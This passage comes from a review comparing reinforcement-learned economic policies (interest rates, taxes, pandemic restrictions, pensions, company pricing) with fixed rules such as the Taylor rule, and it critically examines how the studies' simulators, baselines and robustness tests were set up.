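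They write the Taylor rule as i = r* + π + a(π − π*) + 0.5y, which already includes inflation once, so setting a to 0.5 gives Taylor's total inflation response of 1.5. For their "tuned" version they set a to 1.5, which makes the total response 2.5. They took this value from the literature and did not fit it to the simulator. The study therefore has no optimised fixed rule, although one is easiest to compute in a linear economy.

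Wang and colleagues worry that economic relationships change, but they trained and tested every policy in a simulator with fixed coefficients. They say their results measure how well each algorithm optimises under known dynamics, not how well it would cope with structural breaks or rare events. They also tried giving the program economic data with random measurement errors, but training made limited progress.

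### Training where the exact answer is known

Rawat tested two algorithms on a textbook business-cycle economy, in which a household divides its output between consumption and saving while productivity varies at random. One was deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the algorithm that Hinterlang and Tänzer used. The other was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer and widely used method. He compared them with dynamic programming, which solves the problem directly on a fine grid, and with a formula that is linear in logarithms:

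| Method | Average welfare score (higher is better) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear formula | 45.88 | – |
| Dynamic programming | 45.86 | 14 seconds |
| PPO | 45.82 | 33 seconds per training run |
| DDPG | 45.17 | almost 10 minutes per training run |

This economy is nonlinear, but so mildly that the formula loses nothing. Some nonlinearity is therefore not enough to make learning worthwhile.

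Flak used PPO to train a policy in a linear economy designed so that the best rule's coefficient on inflation is exactly 1.5, as in the Taylor rule. After about 10 million simulated quarters, which took about 20 minutes, the policy's loss was within 0.5 percent of the lowest possible, but its coefficients kept drifting around the right values.

One of Flak's training runs failed after he started it with a response of −1 to inflation and a negative constant, which gave negative interest rates and sent inflation spiralling upwards. Stopping the spiral would have taken much higher rates than the program ever tried, and it was still stuck after 50 million simulated quarters. It found a good policy when he made it explore more widely. Flak concludes that standard methods are far more suitable in a straightforward linear case.

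### When expectations lose their anchor

Flak's main experiments concern an economy where inflation expectations depend on the central bank's record. People expect inflation of

πᵉ = π* + ϑ(π − π*), with ϑ = 1 − e^(−k|π − π*|)

where ϑ is the share of the current deviation that they expect to last. When inflation is on target, ϑ is 0. As inflation moves away, ϑ rises towards 1, and people end up expecting whatever inflation they last saw. The constant k sets how quickly that happens.

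In his simplest version, the central bank cares only about inflation, and shocks don't persist. His figures imply that each point by which the real rate exceeds the natural rate lowers next quarter's inflation by 0.4 points. If the central bank responds to inflation with a coefficient φ, the deviation it should expect next quarter is

[ϑ − 0.4(φ − ϑ)] × (π − π*)

The first ϑ is the part of the deviation that expectations carry forward. The term φ − ϑ is the rise in the real rate, since the policy rate rises by φ and expected inflation by ϑ. The bracket is zero when φ = 3.5ϑ. Because ϑ rises from 0 at the target to 1 far from it, the best response rises from 0 to 3.5, while the Taylor rule's response stays at 1.5.

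The following table applies this with k at 0.15, a value chosen for illustration, and a natural rate of 2 percent:

| Inflation | ϑ | Best response | Best policy rate | Taylor rule's rate | Inflation expected next quarter under the Taylor rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 0.14 | 0.5 | 4.5% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 1.3 | 7.8% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| 8% | 0.59 | 2.1 | 16.5% | 13.0% | 3.4% |
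| 12% | 0.78 | 2.7 | 31.2% | 19.0% | 6.9% |

The Taylor rule tightens too much when inflation is near the target, pushing it below 2 percent, and too little when inflation is at 8 or 12 percent. The very high rates in the fourth column are best only for a central bank that ignores how far output falls.

Flak's program found nearly this response without being told the equations. Inflation typically missed its target by 2.48 points under the program, compared with 2.47 under the best policy and 2.54 under the Taylor rule. The Taylor rule's miss is less than 3 percent larger than the smallest possible (about 5 percent in squared terms), even though its coefficient is wrong at almost every inflation rate. Most of the miss comes from shocks that hit after the central bank has set its rate, which no policy can prevent. Flak also points out that the rule's coefficient of 1.5 is well chosen.

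In *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Monetary Policy-Making*, a National Bank of Georgia working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Dundua and Gorgodze trained interest-rate policies and found that the best ones were significantly nonlinear. They suggest that this could explain why simple rules lack the robustness that central banks need in practice. But a strongly nonlinear policy can be the best one and still bring only a small gain, as in Flak's simplest economy, so a policy's nonlinearity doesn't show how much worse a linear rule would do.

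Dundua and Gorgodze also estimate a neutral policy rate of 6.5 percent, 2.5 points above the constant in Taylor's 1993 formula. A central bank that used Taylor's constant would set its rate too low in every quarter, but it could correct this by raising the constant, without making the rule nonlinear.

### One economy in three versions

Flak then built a fuller simulator from United States data for 1969 to 2024. It adds persistent shocks, a natural rate that drifts, and the zero lower bound. The loss is

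Loss = (π − 2)² + 4y² + 2(Δi)²

He chose the weights so that inflation, the output gap and interest-rate changes each make up about a third of the Taylor rule's loss.

The learned policy is a neural network with roughly 4,500 parameters. Flak trained it with PPO, which makes an interest rate more likely in a given state if its results were better than the critic had estimated. Within one update, changing that likelihood by more than 20 percent doesn't improve the training objective further, so a few lucky episodes can't change the policy drastically. The network receives inflation, the output gap and last quarter's interest rate, but not the natural rate, whose true value the Taylor rule receives every quarter.

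The economy comes in three versions, which differ in how people form expectations:

- In the linear version, ϑ is constant.
- In the calibrated version, ϑ jumps to about 0.77 as soon as inflation passes 2 percent but rises only slowly when inflation falls below it. People expect 4.3 percent when inflation is 5 percent, and 1.3 percent when it is −1 percent.
- In the strongly nonlinear version, ϑ rises smoothly towards 1 as inflation moves away from the target.

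The losses below are relative to the original Taylor rule in the same version:

| Version | Taylor rule | Taylor rule with a mismeasured natural rate | Inertial rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| Calibrated | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 0.89 |
| Strongly nonlinear | 1.00 | 1.67 | up to 34% of runs end in a spiral | 0.51 |

The reduction in loss from learning grows with the nonlinearity, from zero to almost half. In the linear version, the learned policy matched the Taylor rule without access to the natural rate. Flak expects that a Taylor rule with optimised coefficients would easily outperform the learned policy in that version.

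### Where the gain comes from

The learned policy's 11 percent gain over the Taylor rule in the calibrated economy comes mostly from smaller quarter-to-quarter changes in the interest rate. If the loss left out these changes, the gain would shrink to about 0.5 percent by Flak's calculation. The Taylor rule does not take last quarter's rate into account, so nothing in it directly limits the size of changes. Inflation deviates more from target under the learned policy, with a standard deviation of 2.83 points instead of 2.63, while the output gap varies somewhat less.

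Flak also searched a coarse grid of coefficients for a better Taylor rule. The learned policy's loss was about 6 percent below that of the best one he found, so adjusting two coefficients closed roughly half the gap. His search covered only the responses to inflation and the output gap, not a weight on last quarter's rate, which the learned policy could use. The inertial rule has a large one, 0.85, and inflation and output strayed much further under it. A smaller weight might have kept the rate steadier without letting them stray as far.

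The search also left the rule's constant alone, and the simulator's inflation equation gives a reason to change it:

π = 0.67πᵉ + 0.39π₋₁ + 0.25y + shock

If past and expected inflation are both 2 percent and output is at potential, the equation gives inflation of 2.12 percent, so inflation rises slowly. Holding it at 2 percent takes an output gap of about −0.5. Flak noticed that the learned policy keeps output slightly below potential and suggests that it does so as insurance against outbreaks of inflation. Part of the reason may be that this equation needs a negative output gap to keep inflation steady. In a 75-quarter example, average inflation was 2.6 percent under the learned policy and 3.0 percent under the Taylor rule, with average output gaps of −1.1 and −0.7. A fixed rule with a higher constant would also lower both averages.

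In the strongly nonlinear economy, the learned policy stabilises inflation better than the Taylor rule. The standard deviation of inflation from target is 2.28 points, compared with 5.48 under the Taylor rule, and output is also steadier. The learned policy achieves this by moving the interest rate more than the Taylor rule does.

The inflation equation also helps explain why this version is so dangerous. In the calibrated economy, an extra point of inflation adds at most 0.39 + 0.67 × 0.77, or about 0.91 points, to inflation in the next quarter, before any effect through output, so the extra inflation slowly dies out on its own. When ϑ reaches 1, the sum is 1.06, and inflation grows unless the central bank pushes output down.

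The inertial rule raises the rate too slowly for that. If inflation jumps from 2 to 8 percent with output at potential, the Taylor rule raises the rate from 4 to 13 percent, while the inertial rule raises it to only about 5.4 percent. Expected inflation rises by more than this 1.4-point increase, so the real rate falls under the inertial rule. Once expectations have fully lost their anchor, swings in inflation and output shrink by about 4 percent a quarter under the Taylor rule but grow by almost 2 percent a quarter under the inertial rule. These estimates leave aside the zero floor on interest rates and hold only if the other calibrated equations also apply in this version.

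Levin and colleagues had found that slow-moving rules work well in models where people look ahead and expect a rate rise to last. But people in Flak's simulator look only at past inflation, so a promise of higher rates later has no effect on them. His runs also last 125 years each. If spirals were equally likely at any time, a 34 percent chance per run would mean about one spiral every 300 years.

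The figure of 0.51 probably overstates what learning adds, because it comes from a comparison with Taylor's original coefficients, which were never meant for an economy like this. By the same calculation, a rule with responses of 2.5 to inflation and 1 to output would shrink swings by about 7 percent a quarter. Flak reports no search for better coefficients in this version.

The United States economy is also unlikely to be this nonlinear. Flak assumed a ceiling of 1 for ϑ in the strongly nonlinear version, but his estimate from survey data was 0.77, with a standard error of 0.02. Even the calibrated version reduces squared errors in explaining expectations by only about 1 percent compared with a straight line. The data barely distinguish between an economy where the learned policy performs as well as the Taylor rule and one where it performs 11 percent better.

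### Behaviour near the zero floor

In a deep slump, the learned policy cuts the interest rate to zero faster than the Taylor rule and keeps it there longer. If the rate has been at zero for two quarters and output is 2 percent below potential, the learned policy keeps it at zero until inflation reaches about 6 percent. With inflation at 5 percent and the same output gap, Taylor's formula gives a rate of 7.5 percent.

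Waiting makes sense after a collapse in demand, when inflation is likely to be low anyway, but after a supply shock it allows high inflation to continue. The loss function encourages this because a one-point miss on output counts four times as much as a one-point miss on inflation. A central bank with different priorities would have to train a different policy.

In an early version of the simulator, a large fall in demand could start a deflationary spiral. The program learned to hold inflation above the target, which leaves more room to cut rates before they reach zero. Some economists have proposed a higher inflation target for the same reason. Flak considered this behaviour unrealistic and changed the simulator so that expectations stay better anchored when inflation is low. The published policy therefore had little training on deflationary spirals.

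### Missing information

To find out which figures matter most, Flak retrained the policy several times in the calibrated economy, with fewer inputs each time:

| What the policy observes | Loss relative to full information |
|---|---|
| Everything in the simulator | 1.00 |
| Everything except the current shock to expectations | 1.01 |
| Inflation, output gap and last quarter's rate | 1.21 |
| Inflation and last quarter's rate | 2.03 |

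When the policy cannot observe the natural rate, the loss rises by about a fifth. The policy then moves the interest rate more but keeps inflation and output less steady. When it cannot observe the output gap either, the loss is twice as large as under full information, mainly because output becomes much more volatile. The increase would be smaller for a central bank that cared mostly about inflation, because the loss function puts a heavy weight on output, and inflation deviations grow by only 11 percent when the output gap is no longer observed.

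The learned policy that doesn't use the natural rate has a loss about 24 percent lower than a Taylor rule that uses a mismeasured natural rate. This comparison better reflects what a central bank could know, but it is limited because Flak didn't include a first-difference rule, which also avoids the natural rate.

Flak also gave some policies more lagged inputs. Adding the interest rate from two quarters ago cut the loss by 7 percent, to about 17 percent below the original Taylor rule's. The loss fell less when he also added earlier values of inflation and the output gap. He suspects that extra inputs make a good policy harder to find, and Hinterlang and Tänzer had run into a similar problem with lagged inputs during training.

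In all these experiments, every figure the policy received was exact. A central bank can train its policy to handle a missing estimate of the output gap, but it may act with confidence on a wrong one. Flak leaves measurement errors in the policy's inputs to future work.

### No test in a changed economy

Flak doesn't report how a trained policy performs when the simulator's equations or parameters are wrong, though he proposes such tests for future work. His results show how much training can achieve in each of three versions of the economy, but not how a policy trained in one performs in another. This matters a great deal because the data only slightly favour the calibrated version over the linear one.

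Flak also fed the policy real-time United States data from 1965 to 2020. Its interest rates had a correlation of 0.87 with the Federal Reserve's, compared with 0.77 for the Taylor rule. But this result held only for output-gap estimates that resembled those in the simulator. When Flak used a series with a markedly different average and spread, the policy's correlation fell below the Taylor rule's. He interprets this as a sign that the policy had partly overfitted to its simulator.

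He also trained a policy in FRB/US, the Federal Reserve staff's large model, in what he calls a coarse experiment. The policy's loss was 5 percent lower than the Taylor rule's. Inflation varied less under the policy, but unemployment and the interest rate varied more. The experiment shows that the method works in a large, realistic model. It does not show that a policy trained in one model works in another, because he trained this one in FRB/US.

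### Uneven shocks in the euro area

Government debt can also make an economy nonlinear. When debt is high, investors may demand higher interest, which adds to the debt and makes them more nervous. Currency unions face a further difficulty because shocks hit their members unevenly. In 2009, for example, the budget deficit was 11.3 percent of GDP in Spain and 3.2 percent in Germany.

One interest rate can't suit everyone after such a shock. Suppose inflation is 2 percent everywhere, while output is 4 percent below potential in the South and 2 percent above it in a North of equal size. The Taylor rule gives a rate of 3.5 percent for the average gap of −1 percent, but it would give 2 percent for the South alone and 5 percent for the North. Governments have to address the difference through their budgets.

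Khundadze and Semmler (2025), in *European sovereign debt control through reinforcement learning*, simulated monetary and fiscal policy together in two cooperating regions, with targets for inflation, output and public debt. They compared soft actor-critic, an algorithm that rewards the program for keeping its choices varied as well as for meeting its targets, with nonlinear model predictive control. This older method uses the model's equations to plan several periods ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again.

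Khundadze and Semmler report that the learned policy's solutions were comparable to those of an established planning method for nonlinear problems, and in some cases better. This suggests that a trained policy can perform as well as the planning method. The comparison doesn't show how either would perform against a fixed rule, because the planning method recalculates its plan every period and so isn't a fixed rule. The planning method also works in a deterministic setting, while the learned policy faced random shocks.

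### Language models as policymakers

A neural network trained from scratch takes only numbers as input. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) propose instead training a small language model that would also receive information about how economic news and commentary are changing. In each of six simulators, the model chooses a policy instrument and how far to move it, and the simulator calculates the effects.

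They plan to compare trained language models with a linear stabilisation rule in each simulator, using identical shocks, and to test policies in simulators other than the ones they were trained in. The shocks include recessions, rises in production costs and scenarios based on the pandemic. They have not yet reported results for the trained models, so there is no evidence that a language model does better than a fixed rule.

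Dubey and colleagues report a preliminary check on the reward, using actions they picked by hand. In a simulated recession, a small cut raised the loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. After a rise in production costs, tightening policy raised the loss from 2,664 to 2,996. They caution that these scores cover a short period, while the benefits of a change in policy may take several quarters to arrive. A model trained on such a score could learn to leave policy unchanged in a recession even when a cut would help later.

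## Learned tax, relief, pension and company policies under shocks

Outside monetary policy, researchers have rarely tested learned policies under shocks. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) trained an income tax policy and compared it with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) trained policies for restrictions and relief payments in a pandemic. *EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared learned pension policies with fixed rules. In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024), simulated companies learned to set prices and output. Of the four, only the study of companies compares learned behaviour with a hand-written rule under a sudden shock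 that training apparently did not include.

| Study | Who learns | Baseline | Shock or disturbance | Absent from training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | A tax planner and the people it taxes | Saez formula, US federal tax schedule, no tax | None | – |
| Trott and colleagues | 51 state-level governments and the federal government | Replay of actual policies | Restrictions have stronger or weaker effects | Yes |
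| Mi and colleagues | A pension authority, and in some runs a tax authority and a central bank | International Monetary Fund (IMF) pension rule, Saez formula, Taylor rule, historical policies | None, apart from gradual ageing | No |
| Brusatin and colleagues | 1 to 20 of 100 companies | Simple rule for prices and output | Households' propensity to spend jumps by 30% | Apparently |

### A tax planner and taxpayers who learn together

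The Lucas critique applies to taxes too, because a planner that trains on people with fixed working habits will misjudge any tax that differs much from the old one. Chen and colleagues had households learn under a fixed interest-rate rule, while Zheng and colleagues had taxpayers and the planner learn at the same time.

The simulated economy is a small grid on which four or ten people collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The most skilled builders earn up to three times as much per house as the least skilled. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it divides the revenue equally among everyone. The planner observes incomes and trades but not skill.

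Each person's reward rises with coins and falls with labour. Zheng and colleagues tried two rewards for the planner. One is an average of everyone's utility that gives more weight to people with low incomes. The other is equality multiplied by productivity, where productivity is the sum of all incomes. If a tax raises equality from 0.5 to 0.6 and cuts productivity from 1,000 to 900, this second reward rises from 500 to 540.

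Learning on two levels is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem that the other has to solve. If the planner happened to try very high rates early on, people who had not yet learned to earn much would get almost nothing for working and might settle into doing nothing. Training therefore goes in stages:

1. People learn to work and trade without taxes, while the cost of labour rises gradually from a low level.
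2. Taxes begin with a cap of 10 percent on marginal rates, which then rises. The planner sets rates almost at random, so people get practice in responding to many different schedules.
3. The randomness fades and the planner learns which schedules raise welfare, while people go on adjusting to it.

Saez's formula, which he published in 2001, gives the best marginal rate at each income in a simpler economy where everyone makes a single decision:

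Marginal rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight the planner puts on people above that income, relative to the average person. The term a is the income multiplied by the ratio of the number of people earning close to it to the number earning more. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when they keep 1 percent more of each extra coin they earn. If G is 0.4 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 26 percent, while an elasticity of 3 gives 9 percent. The formula is a fixed rule, but its rates change when the distribution of incomes changes.

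Both elasticities in this example come from the study by Zheng and colleagues. A standard regression on simulated incomes gave about 0.87, but when they tried many values in the four-person economy, about 3 gave the highest welfare. They used the better value in each economy, so they tuned the formula in the same simulator where they tested it. Most interest-rate studies did not tune the Taylor rule this way.

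Part of the difference between 0.87 and 3 comes from trade. When the tax rate on high incomes goes up, the best builder buys less wood and stone, so people who sell those materials earn less, even though the higher rate doesn't apply to them. Saez's formula leaves this out because it assumes each person's response has no effect on anyone else.

In a one-step economy without trade, the learned tax and the formula gave almost the same rates and the same welfare, much as Flak's learned policy only matched the Taylor rule in a linear economy. In the grid economy with four people, the learned tax beat the tuned formula by about 8 percent on weighted utility and 12 percent on equality times productivity. With ten people, the gains fell to 2 and 8.6 percent. It is unknown whether they would shrink further with more people.

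Another baseline, a simplified version of the US federal tax schedule, often did better than Saez's formula on equality times productivity, especially with ten people, although nobody had tuned its rates. In one of the six map layouts, the learned tax's lead over the federal schedule on this measure could have been due to chance.

None of these results measure how the planner responds to a shock. Zheng and colleagues averaged them over the last episodes of training, in the same economy and with simulated people who had spent a billion steps adjusting to that planner. Wood and stone reappear at random, so the planner faced ordinary variation in supply but no sudden shortage.

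The tax schedules the planner learned suggest that it could set the wrong rates after a shortage. In some layouts, water divides the map into a half with both resources and a half with only stone. When the two best builders lived in the richer half, the planner taxed incomes between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. When they lived in the poorer half, it did the opposite. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that the method adapts to different economies. But each schedule came from separate training, so a schedule learned before a resource disappeared might not suit the economy afterwards. The planner observes what people own and might adjust its rates without retraining, but the study doesn't test this.

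Zheng and colleagues write that their approach does not suffer from the Lucas critique, since people adapt to the tax. That is true of how simulated people respond to taxes, but it doesn't protect against wrong assumptions about their preferences or skills. Real taxpayers also would not have a billion steps to adjust before the results counted.

The simulated taxpayers also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years. If the marginal rate is 60 percent up to 160 coins and 10 percent above that, a person who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 192 coins in total, but one who earns nothing in the first year and 320 in the second pays only 112. The learned schedule had a similar drop, with the highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and much lower rates just above. Zheng and colleagues found no such avoidance under the federal schedule, where rates rise with income. Welfare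 was still higher under the learned tax, but a planner trained with taxpayers less able to find such strategies could have missed this weakness.

### Restrictions and relief in a simulated pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic was a large real shock with detailed data. Trott and colleagues trained 51 policies, one for each US state and Washington, D.C., to set the strictness of public health restrictions on a ten-level scale. Another policy sets federal payments to households, from nothing to about $55 per person per day. For realism, a state can change its restrictions at most once every 28 days, and the federal government revises its payments every 90 days.

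In the simulator, each state's population consists of people who are susceptible, infected, recovered or vaccinated. The number of new infections each day is

New infections = β × susceptible × infected / population

where β, the transmission rate, falls in a straight line as restrictions get stricter, with a delay of 29 days. Unemployment depends on past changes in restrictions. Trott and colleagues estimated these relationships from data up to November 2020 and used December to choose the remaining settings. With the actual restrictions, the simulator accounted for 80 percent of the variation in unemployment in 2020 but only 39 percent of the variation in deaths. For the first four months of 2021, which they had held back, the figures were 54 and 35 percent. The simulator is therefore weaker on health, which is half of the trade-off that the policies had to learn.

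The policies have a simple, log-linear form so that people can inspect them. Each level of restrictions gets a score, a weighted sum of inputs such as infections, vaccinations and unemployment. The policy picks a level with probability proportional to e raised to that level's score. With only two levels, scored 1 and 0, it would pick the first 73 percent of the time. All states share the same weights, but each has its own constants, so one state can lean towards stricter measures than another in the same conditions.

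Each government maximises

Welfare = α × health index + (1 − α) × economic index

The health index depends on deaths and the economic index on output. Both are scaled so that having no restrictions scores 0 for health and 1 for the economy, and the strictest restrictions score the reverse. Trott and colleagues could not observe the weight, α, that real governments put on health, so they inferred it as the value that would make the actual restrictions look best. This favors the real governments, because it judges them by priorities inferred from their own choices.

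Federal welfare was 4.7 percent higher under the learned policies than under the actual ones, and welfare rose in 33 of the 51 states. The learned policies imposed stricter measures at the start and relaxed them sooner. Fewer people died, but average unemployment was higher.

The learned federal policy also paid out about $35 billion, compared with $630 billion under the actual policy. Some of the gain comes from this saving, which reflects how the objective is defined more than how pandemics work. In the simulator, payments raise a state's economic index but lower the federal one, because the federal government has to borrow the money. The only federal benefit is that states with more support accept stricter restrictions. The federal index doesn't count the benefit to a family that has lost its income, although helping such families was presumably one purpose of the real payments. When Trott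 and colleagues quadrupled the weight on health relative to the economy in the federal objective, payments rose to $4.4 trillion.

The learned policies also had the advantage of hindsight. They start in March 2020 but come from a simulator that uses data from the whole year, including how well restrictions turned out to work. Trott and colleagues acknowledge this and say the later data stand in for the scientific knowledge a government might have had, but real governors did not have that knowledge in March 2020.

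To test robustness, the researchers kept the trained policies and changed the simulator. They made restrictions up to 15 percent more or less effective at slowing transmission, and made unemployment respond up to 50 percent more or less strongly. The learned policies kept their advantage over most of this range but lost it when both responses were far from their training values.

A 15 percent error can decide whether an outbreak grows. Suppose β is 0.20 without restrictions and the strictest restrictions lower it by 0.13, to 0.07. People in the simulator stay infectious for 14 days on average, so early in the outbreak each infects 0.98 others, and infections slowly decline. If the restrictions are 15 percent less effective, β is about 0.09, each person infects 1.25 others, and infections grow.

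This tests the learned policies outside their training conditions, but the baseline makes the test easy to pass. The baseline repeats the actual policies, with the same restrictions on the same dates whatever happens in the simulator, while the learned policies can tighten if infections turn out higher than expected. A fixed rule could do this as well, for example by tightening one level whenever infections pass a threshold and relaxing when they fall below another. The study includes no such rule, so its results support reacting to new data but don't show whether training is the best way to decide how to react.

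Another possible weakness in the learned weights is that they shift the policy strongly towards lighter restrictions as the days pass, regardless of infections. That works in a simulator with a single variant of the virus, permanent immunity after infection and vaccines that always arrive in January 2021. If a more infectious variant appeared in the second year, the weight on elapsed time would push the policy to relax too early. The robustness test would not reveal this, because it changed how well restrictions work but not the transmission rate without them. Trott and colleagues noticed the reliance on elapsed time, which would be much harder to spot in a large neural network, and suggest that a policymaker could reduce or remove it.

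### Pension funds in an ageing population

Population ageing is slower than a pandemic and easier to foresee. Mi and colleagues built EconGym, a platform on which researchers can combine households, companies, banks and governments and choose how each makes decisions. In their pension experiment, 1,000 simulated people age, retire and die at rates taken from 2022 US data. A pension authority sets the retirement age and the contribution rate, among other things.

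One study compared four ways of running a pension fund. The fund ran out first under the historical policy, with retirement at 67, and lasted longer under an IMF rule for adjusting pensions. A large language model produced high utility per person, but the fund did not last as long as it did under reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learned policy kept the fund going for 165 years, almost 100 years longer than the historical policy. Raising a fixed retirement age from 60 to 70 postponed the fund's exhaustion by only 15 years.

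The gap is impressive, but the learned policy was trained for this goal, since the pension authority's reward in EconGym is the sustainability of the fund. Mi and colleagues describe no attempt to tune the IMF rule to the simulated population. They also report that the learned policy achieved the highest total output and utility, although it lagged in some years. These totals grow with the length of the run. At the same annual output, an economy that lasts 165 years produces about two and a half times as much as one that lasts 65.

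The simulated people may also make the learned policy look better than it is. They imitate saving and working habits from a 2022 survey and don't relearn them when the pension system changes. Real workers who expected to retire much later or pay much higher contributions might save less or look for ways to avoid contributing. The simulated population also ages in the same gradual way throughout, and the experiment includes no shock like a stock market crash or a sudden rise in life expectancy.

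Mi and colleagues also ran 33 combinations of tax, pension and interest-rate policies, with some authorities following fixed rules and others following learned policies. The table shows nine of them. Rawat compared two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and PPO. A higher Gini index means more inequality.

| Tax | Pensions | Central bank | Years the run lasted | GDP (billions) | Welfare (millions) | Gini index |
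|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saez formula | IMF rule | Taylor rule | 84 | 18.4 | 1.26 | 0.47 |
| Saez formula | DDPG | Taylor rule | 82 | 11.0 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Saez formula | PPO | Taylor rule | 54 | 18.5 | 1.06 | 0.43 |
| Saez formula | DDPG | DDPG | 79 | 26.3 | 1.19 | 0.33 |
| Saez formula | DDPG | Language model | 78 | 30.6 | 1.17 | 0.32 |
| Historical | Historical | Historical | 78 | 24.1 | 1.22 | 0.39 |
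| DDPG | DDPG | DDPG | 2 | 0.4 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| PPO | PPO | PPO | 5 | 1.5 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
| PPO (second entry) | PPO | PPO | 54 | 11.8 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The full table in Mi and colleagues' paper doesn't support the claim in their main text that replacing the IMF rule with a learned pension policy, while keeping the Saez formula and the Taylor rule, significantly improved results. With a DDPG pension policy, the economy did worse on all four measures than it did with all three fixed rules. With PPO, output was about the same and inequality was lower, but so was welfare, and the run ended 30 years earlier. The economy lasted longer with the three fixed rules than with any of the other 32 combinations, and welfare tied for the highest.

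They also conclude that mixtures of fixed rules and learned policies consistently do best, but "consistently" is too strong. Two mixtures in the table had much higher output and lower inequality than the three fixed rules, with slightly lower welfare. Others did badly. When the central bank used PPO alongside the Saez formula and a DDPG pension policy, the run lasted 49 years, with an output of 11.2 billion.

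Runs in which all three authorities learned at once usually collapsed early, perhaps because each authority's problem keeps changing as the other two learn. The two PPO entries have the same labels but lasted 5 and 54 years, which suggests that results depend heavily on the training run or on settings that the table leaves out. Other entries look like errors. With the Saez formula and historical pensions, every figure is identical whether the central bank follows the Taylor rule or uses DDPG, so either the central bank made no difference in those runs or the table repeats a result. The table has no margins of error, so small differences between the combinations mean little.

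### When companies learn

A central bank or a pension authority is at least supposed to act for everyone, while a company that learns to set prices acts for its owners. Brusatin and colleagues studied what happens to the rest of the economy when some companies learn. They started from an existing simulator with 1,000 workers, a bank, 20 makers of machinery and 100 companies that sell consumer goods. Each of the 100 compares its price with the market average and its output with demand, then follows a simple rule:

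| | Price below average | Price at or above average |
|---|---|---|
| No unsold goods | Raise the price | Raise output |
| Unsold goods | Cut output | Cut the price |

The researchers replaced between one and 20 of these companies with learners that use tabular Q-learning, the method that produced Wang and colleagues' best interest-rate policy. The learners observe the same two things as the rule. Each learner's reward is its profit, or a fixed penalty if it goes bankrupt.

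What a company learned depended on how many sellers each shopper compared. When shoppers compared only two, a single learning company charged very high prices and sold little. When they compared five, it priced slightly below its competitors and took a large share of the market. In both cases it earned more than companies that followed the rule.

When three or more learners shared a single table of values, undercutting stopped being profitable because they were competing with each other. They settled on moderate output at about the market price, and their average profits fell sharply. When learners had separate tables, some kept undercutting while others followed the market, and with 15 or more learners a third group charged high prices. These learners never communicated, but together they earned more than those with a shared table.

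Average output rose in every case, however many companies learned and whether or not they shared a table. With one or two learners, output varied more over time than in the economy where every company followed the rule, because the learners' low prices drove rule-following competitors into bankruptcy. With three or more learners and a shared table, output was steadier than under the rule. Learners with separate tables made output more volatile than learners with a shared one, although the problem eased as their number grew.

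A learned policy can therefore benefit the company using it while weakening the whole economy. A company's reward includes its own bankruptcy but not the bankruptcies it causes, so training gives it no reason to avoid causing them. Testing one company's policy by its profits would not reveal the damage, and might favour the most harmful policy. The policy that was best for stability was less profitable, so competing companies would have little reason to choose it. Companies in the simulator never change their pricing rule, even when they keep losing customers to a cheaper competitor. Real companies eventually would, so the damage may be smaller in a real economy.

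Brusatin and colleagues then suddenly raised all households' propensity to spend by 30 percent, with seven learners among the 100 companies. They do not mention such a jump in their description of training. Consumption returned to its earlier level faster than in the economy without learners, and prices rose less. The effect was strongest when the learners shared a table, but separately trained companies also responded better than the rule, even though they made output less steady than a shared table did in normal times. A policy can therefore help an economy recover quickly from a shock without keeping it as steady in normal times.

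This is better evidence of robustness than the tax and pension experiments offer. The robustness may be partly because the companies observe demand relative to their own output, so a 30 percent jump in demand looks like a larger version of an ordinary shortage. A company treats any shortage beyond the range of the table as the largest one in the table.

But this is only one shock, and it favours companies. A collapse in demand or a jump in costs would push more of them towards bankruptcy, which is where undercutting did harm. Brusatin and colleagues also took the pricing rule's settings from the original simulator, and a rule that raised output faster after a shortage might have closed some of the gap.

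Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2024), in *ABIDES-Economist*, let households, companies, the government and the central bank all learn. In one scenario, a shock raises the productivity of one of two companies, and they compare its price changes with the other's. They report that the companies behave as one would intuitively expect. This scenario does not test whether learned policies stabilise an economy better than fixed rules.

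Their central bank also has an unusual objective. It loses reward when inflation misses its target, as in the usual quadratic loss, but it gains reward from higher production even above potential output. After a productivity shock like the one in their scenario, a central bank trained on this objective could earn more reward by accepting extra inflation in exchange for more production, even if the economy were already overheating.

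## What limits a learned policy outside its training distribution

Hardly any experiments so far have tested a trained policy in an economy that worked differently from its simulator. Explanations of why a policy might fail there must therefore draw on how training works, on robots and video games, where such tests are easy to run, and on economic models in which households learn too. Several of the problems also affect fixed rules.

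### Shocks that training hardly ever produces

A program learns to handle a deep slump only if its simulator produces some. Simulators often draw shocks from a normal distribution, which makes large ones very rare. Hinterlang and Tänzer's 500 episodes amount to at most 25,000 quarters. If a variable follows a normal distribution, that many quarters should contain roughly this many extreme values:

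| Distance from the average | Expected number in 25,000 quarters |
|---|---|
| More than 2 standard deviations | 1,140 |
| More than 3 | 67 |
| More than 4 | 1.6 |
| More than 5 | 0.01 |

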